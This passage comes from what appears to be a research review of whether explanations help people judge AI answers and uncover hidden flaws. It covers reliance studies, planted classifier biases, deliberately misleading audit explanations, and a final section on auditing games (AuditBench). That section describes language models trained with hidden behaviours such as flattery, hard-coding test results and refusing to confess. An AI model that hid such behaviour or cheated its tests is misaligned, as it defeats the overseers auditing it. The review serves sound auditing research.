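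Neither method has yet been compared with its natural baseline. The share of other attempts that reached the same answer already gives a simple confidence figure, and the stronger model could just state whether it agrees. Zhu and colleagues also measured the gains with model raters. This is a particular problem for the changes of style, which are meant to save the reader effort, because a model doesn't get tired as it reads. The paper cites a study in which a more readable format helped people find errors.

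### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tests several kinds of text on people who can follow an argument but can't easily solve the problem themselves. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25, and the problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

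One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The last column of the table uses the payoffs from the earlier worked example (1 for accepting a right answer, −3 for accepting a wrong one) and assumes the AI is right 80% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Average payoff |
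|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 46% | 47% | 0.16 |
| Argument for | 74% | 42% | 44% | 0.24 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 46% | 42% | 0.28 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 49% | 44% | 0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 41% | 0.26 |

People rejected about 46% of wrong answers at baseline (another published table implies 47%). Showing them an argument for the answer lowered this to 42%, and showing them arguments on both sides instead raised it to 53%. The one-sided argument was therefore harmful for someone who mainly fears accepting a wrong answer, but arguments on both sides were useful.

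The paper's main measure, *false trust*, gives a different result. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest for people who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument led people to accept about 4 more wrong answers in every hundred, but also 14 more right ones, so a smaller share of what they accepted was wrong. The paper's text states that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation, which contradicts its table.

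The figures also don't support the claim that only two-sided arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On $d'$, the measure of discrimination used earlier for model judges, people scored 0.16 with no explanation, 0.44 with the one-sided argument, 0.54 with both sides and 0.57 with the reasoning trace. The payoffs also depend on how often the AI is wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, the trace gives a slightly higher payoff than the other conditions. If it is wrong half the time, as in the experiment, two-sided arguments lead to the smallest loss, though a person who rejected every answer would lose nothing.

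All these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, too few to distinguish 53% from 46%, and the main text gives no significance tests.

The two-sided arguments are also less informative than they sound, because the model that wrote them did not know whether the answer was right and had to produce objections either way. In the published example, the answer is correct, and the argument against it lists mistakes someone could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for part of an integral. Objections like these may work mainly as a reminder to be careful. A placebo group that saw the same generic warnings for every problem would show how much the specific content adds.

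Participants were poor at judging what helped them. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the AI's answer on 83% of problems, and the reasoning trace on only 57%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. A muddled trace may usefully warn people that the answer could be wrong, and a tidy summary would remove that warning.

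### A case where written explanations helped a lot

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report a far better result on logic questions from the American law school admission test. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten hard questions each, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Each group of 20 students saw something different:

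| Shown with the question | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's answer and its probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| AI's answer and its own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students with the AI's explanations beat every other group by a statistically significant margin. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. The study had no unaided group, so it can't show that they achieved complementary performance.

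Of the 24-percentage-point gain over the AI's answer alone, 16 points came from students following the AI more often when it was right, and 8 came from correcting more of its errors. Students who saw only the AI's answer trusted it too little, since they would have scored 60% by copying it every time. Even a merely persuasive explanation would therefore raise accuracy. But persuasion alone would have made students worse when the AI was wrong, and they got better at correcting its errors. Cohen and colleagues report that this improvement was significant across the groups, but they print exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

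The same team found nothing similar with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 25% to more than 50%, but nothing added to the answer made a significant difference. Students who saw a written explanation of the AI's answer recovered from only 16% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups narrowly missed significance. In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate but no more confident, and the explanation then raised only their confidence.

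Explanations gave no better results when the task was to make predictions about people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

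Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, although Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The most persuasive version had a smaller effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why following a mostly accurate AI more often didn't make people more accurate.

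### Why the results differ

Most of these results fit Fok and Weld's idea that explanations help only when people can use them to check an answer. In a logic question, the passage and the options are on the page, so if the AI writes that option C assumes what it is trying to prove, the reader can check option C. But a student's age and study time don't settle whether the student passes or fails, and an explanation that repeats those facts gives the reader nothing new to check. People can check answers to the puzzles, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal explanation back into shapes takes so much effort that the explanation may not help. In the engineering exam experiment, the researchers deliberately chose problems that were too hard for participants to verify alone.

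A test also has to leave room for explanations to improve people's accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' study, students judging maths answers were already right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer. The problems were checkable, but students who could check the answers themselves had little use for the justification.

It may be just as important that the researchers in the law school study asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about *every* option, as the appendix reports. When it chose the wrong option, students could still read what it had written about the right one and compare the two. The explanations were therefore closer to arguments for and against than to a defence of a single answer. In the income and pass/fail study, the researchers prompted the AI only to support its prediction. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used the same kind of logic question as the law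 school study, arguments for only the AI's answer did not help people catch its errors.

These accounts are hard to separate because the studies differ in their models, participants and tasks. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own comparison of logic questions with puzzles. A cleaner experiment would use one model and one set of logic questions, and give some people a case for the model's answer and others an equally long comparison of all the options. Only the comparison should help people catch errors if coverage explains the results. If both help, the ease of checking text against text is the better explanation.

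### Sources and inconsistencies

A link to a source lets people check a claim even if they couldn't have worked it out themselves. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

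Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Yet both made people more confident, less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, and more likely to rate Theta's justification highly. A company that chose between explanations and sources by user ratings could easily pick explanations, which make errors harder to catch.

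People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction than when it had a consistent explanation or none. This finding needs more support, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and those three questions may have been unusual in other ways. But it fits with the success of reflect-and-rephrase, which is designed to reveal disagreements, and with the better judgements people made when they found a reasoning trace unhelpful.

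Showing an explanation alongside a source may weaken the source's effect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked non-experts to judge factual claims and an AI's verdicts on them, with the option of inspecting the evidence. Participants used the evidence in every condition, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is sensible if people can tell which explanations are flawed, but risky if the most serious errors come with well-written explanations.

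Even when people see that support is missing, they may not act on it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that breaks a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the papers. It marks claims that lack support, as well as important claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with one that showed ordinary citations. They trusted the AI significantly less with the detailed interface, but they did not change its text significantly more. Their comments suggested that they welcomed the extra information but found the screen cluttered and were short of time.

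That result is weaker evidence of overreliance than it seems, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by the number of characters that people changed. Someone who corrects "increases" to "decreases" changes only two characters but may fix the most serious error in the text. Counting the unsupported claims that remained after editing would be a better test of whether the interface helped people verify the text.

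### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Explanations can also help by making answers easier to check. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) prompts a model to break its solution into self-contained steps. Each step states its goal, the assumptions it uses and its result. A reader can click on an assumption to see which earlier step it came from. The reader can also correct a faulty step and have the model continue from there, keeping the sound steps before it.

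The format did not make the model less accurate on mathematics, and users found it more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text, though these are only their impressions. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people overrely less on AI when checking takes less effort, so smaller steps should also reduce overreliance. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, however, numbered steps gave little benefit to models acting as raters. People might benefit more because, unlike models, they tire of long derivations.

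Developers can also train models to give answers that are easier to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model (the prover) writes solutions and another (the verifier) learns to judge them. Training rewards the prover for correct solutions that the verifier recognises as correct. Zhu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which this training also made solutions clearer to human readers. But a model trained to be both correct and easy to check may solve fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a drawback called the *legibility tax*.

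*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by giving the two jobs to different models. A solver, which the training leaves unchanged, finds the solution, and a translator learns to rewrite it in a form that the verifier can check. In the experiments, the solutions became easier to follow without a loss of accuracy. The translator also has to be faithful to the solver's work, because repairing or disguising a faulty step would hide the error the reader needs to find. The paper leaves tests with people to future work. Such a test would need to show people wrong solutions in both original and translated forms, and count how many they catch in each form.

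## Testing whether explanations reveal a classifier's learned bias

A classifier can give correct answers for the wrong reason. The imagined glioma network that reads a hospital's tag could grade most scans correctly until it was used on scans from elsewhere. Until then, surgeons who checked its grades one at a time would find few mistakes and have little reason to suspect it.

To find out whether explanations expose such a bias, researchers need to know which models have one, so they usually create one deliberately. They plant a spurious signal in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and train a second model on data without the signal for comparison. They then test whether people who see explanations can tell the two models apart.

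In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) say that a planted signal should be easy for a model to learn, but that people shouldn't be able to spot it in the raw data. An earlier experiment inserted the word "text" at random into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, which made the sentences ungrammatical. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative sentence that contained the word "movie". The remaining sentences were genuine, but "movie" now appeared only in positive ones. On test sentences containing "movie", the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing, which confirmed that it had learned the false rule.

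Researchers can also check whether a classifier relies on a cue that nobody planted. *UNMASK* (2026) uses texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with that cue. If a classifier predicts the usual label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, it probably relies on the cue.

### Wolves and huskies

The best-known test of this kind is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that introduced LIME. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labeled almost any animal in snow as a wolf.

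The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including mistakes on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, and said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that most supported the prediction, and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

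The study had no unbiased classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether LIME would also have made students distrust a good one. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look could account for some of the change. The researchers had also chosen a conspicuous flaw and photographs that displayed it, and nearly half the students guessed the flaw without explanations.

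An auditor usually has to find the revealing cases first. In the film review data, the "movie" rule affected fewer than 3.3% of sentences. An auditor who read explanations for 20 random sentences would have at best an even chance of seeing the word at least once, and would need to read about 90 for a 95% chance. Idahl and colleagues point out that a study that shows only cases with the flaw assumes those cases have already been found.

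Ribeiro and colleagues did include a better model in another experiment. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and one relied heavily on irrelevant words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, against 88.6% for a version trained without many of these words. On ordinary web pages, it was right only 57.3% of the time, against 69.0% for the other version. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, and they did better still when an algorithm chose posts that covered many of the important words. But these workers were comparing two models, whereas an auditor with a single model has to decide whether anything is wrong with it.

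### When people don't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a much fuller test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays that show a child's stage of development, X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of every child in the pre-puberty class.

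To confirm that a model $f$ relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had not placed in the linked class $j$. If $T(x)$ is image $x$ with the signal added, the *spurious score* is

$$P\bigl(f(T(x))=j \mid f(x)\neq j\bigr),$$

the share of these images that the model moves into the linked class. They called a model biased if its score was above 0.85 for a signal, and clean if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. These thresholds make the right answer clear but leave out models that rely on a signal only moderately. A newer benchmark, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), varies how closely the signal is tied to the class, which would let researchers test weaker biases.

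Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, concept scores and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. For the heatmaps, they computed three measures of visual similarity. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays, with guided backpropagation, one of the four heatmap methods, shown separately:

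| Question | Heatmaps compared | Good result | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the heatmap show a known signal? | Biased model's heatmap and a map of the signal alone | High | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Does it give a warning when the signal is unknown and absent from the image? | Biased and clean models' heatmaps, without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
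| Does it raise false alarms? | Biased and clean models' heatmaps, with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

Heatmaps showed the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps give no warning of an unknown signal. That fits guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely changed between biased and clean models. But for the tag, the other three methods had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three datasets, close to "weak similarity" on their scale. Those heatmaps differed perhaps because of the bias, or because any two separately trained networks produce different heatmaps. Comparing two clean models would help settle this, but an auditor with only one model would still have no clean heatmap to compare.

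The evidence that heatmaps raise false alarms is more convincing. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain gradient method's heatmaps had a similarity score of 0.71 with a map of the tag alone when the model was biased, and 0.76 when it was clean. A bright tag in one of these heatmaps was therefore not evidence that the model used the tag.

Concept scores from TCAV, which requires the user to define each concept with example images, raised fewer false alarms. TCAV detected the tag and the stripe if the user thought to test for them, but it did not detect the blur. Scores for other concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not reveal the bias. Lists of influential training images could also reveal a signal, but only if the auditor started with an image that contained it.

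Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group to find them unprompted. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Biased model, not told | Clean model, told | Biased model, told |
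|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that concept scores were the only explanations that worked, and only for people who knew what to look for. They judged explanations by whether people rejected the biased model, and only one median was below 3.

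Some explanations look more useful when the ratings of the two models are compared. People with heatmaps or concept scores rated the biased model a point lower than the clean one, whether or not they knew what to look for, while people without explanations never rated it lower. Heatmaps and concept scores may have made people more suspicious of the biased model, but not enough to reject it. The evidence is limited because whole-number medians are crude and the reported significance tests compare explanations with each other, not biased models with clean ones. Influential training images seem to have made people equally wary of both models, since the two got the same rating.

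### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain plenty of evidence of bias even if people can't see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased models and 100 clean ones. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model it explained was biased. They trained this classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and scored it by its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each.

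The score is based on information theory. If half the explanations come from biased models, the lowest average loss any classifier can achieve is

$$1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{biased}},P_{\text{clean}})$$

bits. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 when their explanations never overlap. In practice, the classifiers were rarely good enough to estimate this quantity, so the researchers report accuracy, for which 50% means no useful information.

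They used two datasets of simple shapes, one flat (dSprites) and one three-dimensional (3dshapes), and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise:

| Explanation | Accuracy, dSprites | Accuracy, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept predictions | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heatmaps of images that had no planted signal and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would help a person. They also found that the older similarity measures can mislead. Maps of pure noise scored 0.97 on the measure for known signals, but the new method correctly put them at about 51%.

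This is good evidence that the information exists, but "unknown" has a different meaning here because the classifier trained on labelled explanations from many models with the same planted signal. An auditor facing a new model would not have those explanations. A harder test would train the classifier on explanations from models biased by a square and test it on explanations from models biased by a stripe. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the machine that could identify biased models had far more help than the people who mostly failed to reject them.

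Some newer methods try to make the evidence of a bias visible. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had added to training photographs. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. An ordinary heatmap of that sheep's photograph couldn't reveal the patch, because the patch wasn't there. The new method found the training image that most influenced the mistake and highlighted the patch in it. This addresses the case where heatmaps are least effective, but only a user study could show how many auditors would understand the result.

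Even a study with people may not measure whether explanations help them discover a bias. For example, *DEXTER* (2025) presents a tool for finding biases in image classifiers, but its study had 100 crowd workers judge how well the tool's generated images matched the regions the classifier attended to.

### How often a flagged model is biased

Researchers often test equal numbers of biased and clean models, but an auditor may see far fewer biased ones. Suppose that 10% of models are biased, and that people with explanations flag 70% of biased models and 30% of clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is biased is

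$$\frac{0.1\times0.7}{0.1\times0.7+0.9\times0.3}=\frac{0.07}{0.34}\approx21\%.$$

If 100 of 1,000 models were biased, people would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 270. They would clear the other 660, including 30 biased models. About 21% of their flags would be correct, compared with 70% in a study where half the models were biased, so the same explanations would look much more reliable in that study.

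The flags could still be useful. Suppose a full investigation always finds and fixes a bias. There are 270 clean models for every 70 biased ones among those flagged, so investigating a flagged model is worthwhile if clearing a biased model is more than about 3.9 times as bad as investigating a clean one. If it is more than 21 times as bad, the auditor should investigate the unflagged models too, so the explanations affect the decision only when the ratio is between those two figures.

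If 10% of models are biased, reducing false alarms would make people's flags more accurate than catching every biased model would. If people flagged all the biased models but still flagged 30% of the clean ones, only 27% of their flags would be correct. If they still caught 70% of the biased models but flagged only 8% of the clean ones, about half their flags would be correct. A study without a clean model, like the one with wolves and huskies, can't measure the false alarm rate.

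### Noticing unfair decisions

Social bias needs separate tests because a feature such as gender can be statistically informative and still be wrong to use. Snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, but gender may predict loan repayment in past data if earlier discrimination led women to repay fewer loans. A model that uses gender could then look more accurate on that data.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The AI was deliberately biased, predicting that 60% of men and 40% of women would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and the AI penalised women's colleges. The explanations were bar charts showing how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

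The researchers measured fairness by dividing women's acceptance rate by men's, so 1 means equal rates. The AI alone scored 0.67. People made fairer decisions than the AI in every condition, but with either kind of bias, explanations made their decisions less fair and led them to accept fewer women. Those who saw gender in the charts were more likely to recognise that the AI was unfair, but they still followed it more. Those who saw universities were no more likely to notice. Some even adopted the AI's bias about colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

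Explanations also raised measured accuracy, but this doesn't count in their favour. The researchers had assigned genders to correlate with repayment, so accepting fewer women was partly scored as greater accuracy.

After ten applicants, everyone learned that the AI had failed a common legal test for discrimination, and some also learned which colleges were mostly for women. People who saw explanations of the university-based model then made fairer decisions. But people with both explanations and this information still did not make significantly fairer decisions than people with neither. One participant quoted by Goyal and colleagues reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

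A later experiment seems more encouraging. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to grant or deny parole alone, with AI advice, and with both advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. The advice and charts were simulated. The average gap between a person's accuracy for black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with advice, and 11 with advice and the chart.

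However, people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap but ignored its direction, so chance gaps could not cancel out, and chance gaps are larger over fewer decisions. Someone with no racial bias who made random errors 40% of the time would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation found no significant problem with the design, but these figures are close enough to the results that the charts may have had no effect on bias. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether they did.

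Explanations that help a machine find social bias may not help people find it. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compared automatic bias detection with a small human audit of a hate-speech classifier. Some explanation methods worked consistently for both, while others showed large gaps between the two.

### Explanations designed to mislead

A company that wants its model to pass an audit may itself choose the explanation. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed how such a company could hide a bias without misstating the model's predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then generated a set of simple rules to imitate it. Their algorithm excluded any rule that mentioned race or gender and favoured rules with features people would expect, such as previous time in jail.

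The usual check on such an explanation is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which its rules give the same answer as the model. But other features can stand in for race, so rules that don't use race can still reproduce a racist model's decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can be misleading even with perfect fidelity.

In a test with 47 law students, participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw the misleading explanation as when they saw its real rules. This means at most about one in ten trusted it after seeing the real rules, so participants generally recognised the bias when the rules showed it. Reading the misleading explanation more carefully wouldn't have helped an auditor, because it left out the evidence of bias.

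Automatic checks may help detect some kinds of deceptive explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests models altered so that LIME and SHAP make a discriminatory feature look unimportant. Its measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones.

### Detecting, naming and fixing

Someone can suspect a model without knowing what is wrong with it. The deployment ratings collected by Adebayo and colleagues measure suspicion, so a low rating from someone who disliked the wrong feature would still have counted as a success. In the wolf study, three independent readers checked whether each student had mentioned the snow. But a student who listed every possible flaw would probably have mentioned it too, so studies should limit the number of guesses or count how often people blame the same feature in a model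 without the bias.

A heatmap can show where a bias is without showing what it is. If the heatmap highlights the background, the model could be using the blur, the colour or the scenery. Counterfactual images may be clearer. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), an algorithm alters a photograph until the classification changes, for instance from "not smiling" to "smiling". If only one thing in the photograph changes and it has nothing to do with smiling, the model is probably using it as a shortcut.

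People can also improve a classifier without naming its bias. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations of the flawed religion classifier, asked them to delete words that seemed irrelevant, and retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifier was much more accurate on new web pages. The workers knew nothing about machine learning or these web pages. But the study had no comparison group that chose words without seeing explanations, and it didn't test whether workers would damage a good classifier by deleting useful words.

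*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. A teacher gives feedback on counterfactual images, and the method uses this feedback to correct the classifier. It outperformed other correction methods on five datasets without needing to know the spurious signal in advance.

Deleting a header word is an easy fix because no other word can quite replace it. But a bank that removed gender from its loan model could still penalise applicants from women's colleges, so an auditor could identify the bias correctly and fail to fix it.

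## Testing whether explanations reveal hidden behaviours in language models

A language model can have faults that are harder to spot than an image classifier's reliance on a hospital tag. It might flatter every user, favour one country's interests in policy advice, or write code that only appears to solve a problem. Such behaviour might appear only in situations that an auditor never thinks to try, and the model might deny it when asked.

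Researchers play an *auditing game* to test whether a tool helps uncover hidden behaviours. They train a behaviour into a model, give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the investigator names it. The tool's utility is the investigator's success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it.

Some of the tools explain what happens inside the model, while others only prompt it in unusual ways. The prompting tools are a natural baseline for the explanations.

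### What the score depends on

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many guesses investigators could submit and how much time they had. An investigator allowed ten guesses can succeed with nine wrong ones, and someone would have to test all ten before acting on them. A tool that speeds up the search could raise the success rate under a tight time limit but make no difference under a loose one.

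Another language model usually judges whether a guess matches the planted behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that an existing grader gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. They checked the new grader against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change may well be fair, but it favours the kind of tool they were testing.

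The score also depends on how researchers train the behaviour into the model. They mostly use either conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour or invented documents, such as news articles or research reports, that describe the model as having it. Training on documents exposes the model to descriptions of its hidden behaviour, which gives an investigator something to find besides the behaviour itself.

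### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another becomes more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. For each behaviour, they combined both planting methods with two ways of training the model not to confess. The milder way shows the model examples of not confessing, and the tougher one also penalises confessions.

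The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted ten guesses for another model to judge. The researchers tried 13 set-ups: conversation alone, and conversation plus one of 12 tools. They ran each set-up 16 times on every model.

| What the investigator had besides conversation | Behaviours found |
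|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that sets up many varied conversations in which the model writes the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes many varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
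| Answers from a model whose internal activity the tool pushes towards honesty | 22.3% |

An auditor who tested every guess would need to test about 28 guesses for each behaviour found by conversation alone, and about 17 with the best helper.

Five of the tools used the model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders listed the active features, each with a label in words. The *logit lens* showed which words ranked as most likely partway through the model's computation. An *activation oracle*, a second language model, described the activity in prose. The other two were steering tools, which changed the activity and showed how the answer changed.

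How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same training, the rate barely changed. With the tougher training, it fell by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones. These changes nearly cancel out, but the average includes honesty steering, which lowered the rate in all four groups. The published figures imply that the other four tools raised it by about 3 points on average.

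The best helper found 58.0% of behaviours overall, but its success varied greatly with how the models were trained. It found 86.6% and 82.6% in the two kinds of document-trained model, which implies only about 31% in the transcript-trained half. A model that has to continue raw text may well produce something like the documents it was trained on, so the helper was probably detecting traces of how the behaviours were planted. On transcript-trained models with the tougher training, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

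Small differences between tools are weak evidence that one is better than another. Sixteen runs per model give a precise average for these 56 models, but any conclusion about other behaviours rests on 14 examples. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark, like the study of wolves and huskies, cannot measure false alarms, and it does not penalise wrong guesses.

### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

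Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' outputs without the investigator, for instance by asking a judge who knew the behaviour whether an output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

The investigating agent sometimes hardly uses the tool. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it could choose how the model's answer began, it often chose words the model would have produced anyway. This explains why the helpers made such a difference, since they use the same techniques but vary the prompts for the agent.

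A tool can also distract the agents that use it. Agents that read summaries of automated conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

Finally, evidence is easier to recognise when one already knows the answer. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". A judge who knows about the cheating can see the connection, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed it.

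Sparse autoencoder features can help a lot when they suggest a specific question. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features included AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles (14 of 16) and two of the prompting helpers (15 of 16 each) still did better.

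Guo and colleagues measured this gap in their small toxicity audit. They trained one network on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. The language model Qwen3-14B served as the auditor. It received a comment, the text that one of the networks generated from it, and the labels of the one to five most important sparse autoencoder features, and had to identify which network had generated the text.

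An ideal reasoner gained more from each added feature up to three, by which point the features alone provided about 96% of the value available in the task. Qwen's accuracy improved much less:

| Features shown | Gain in Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

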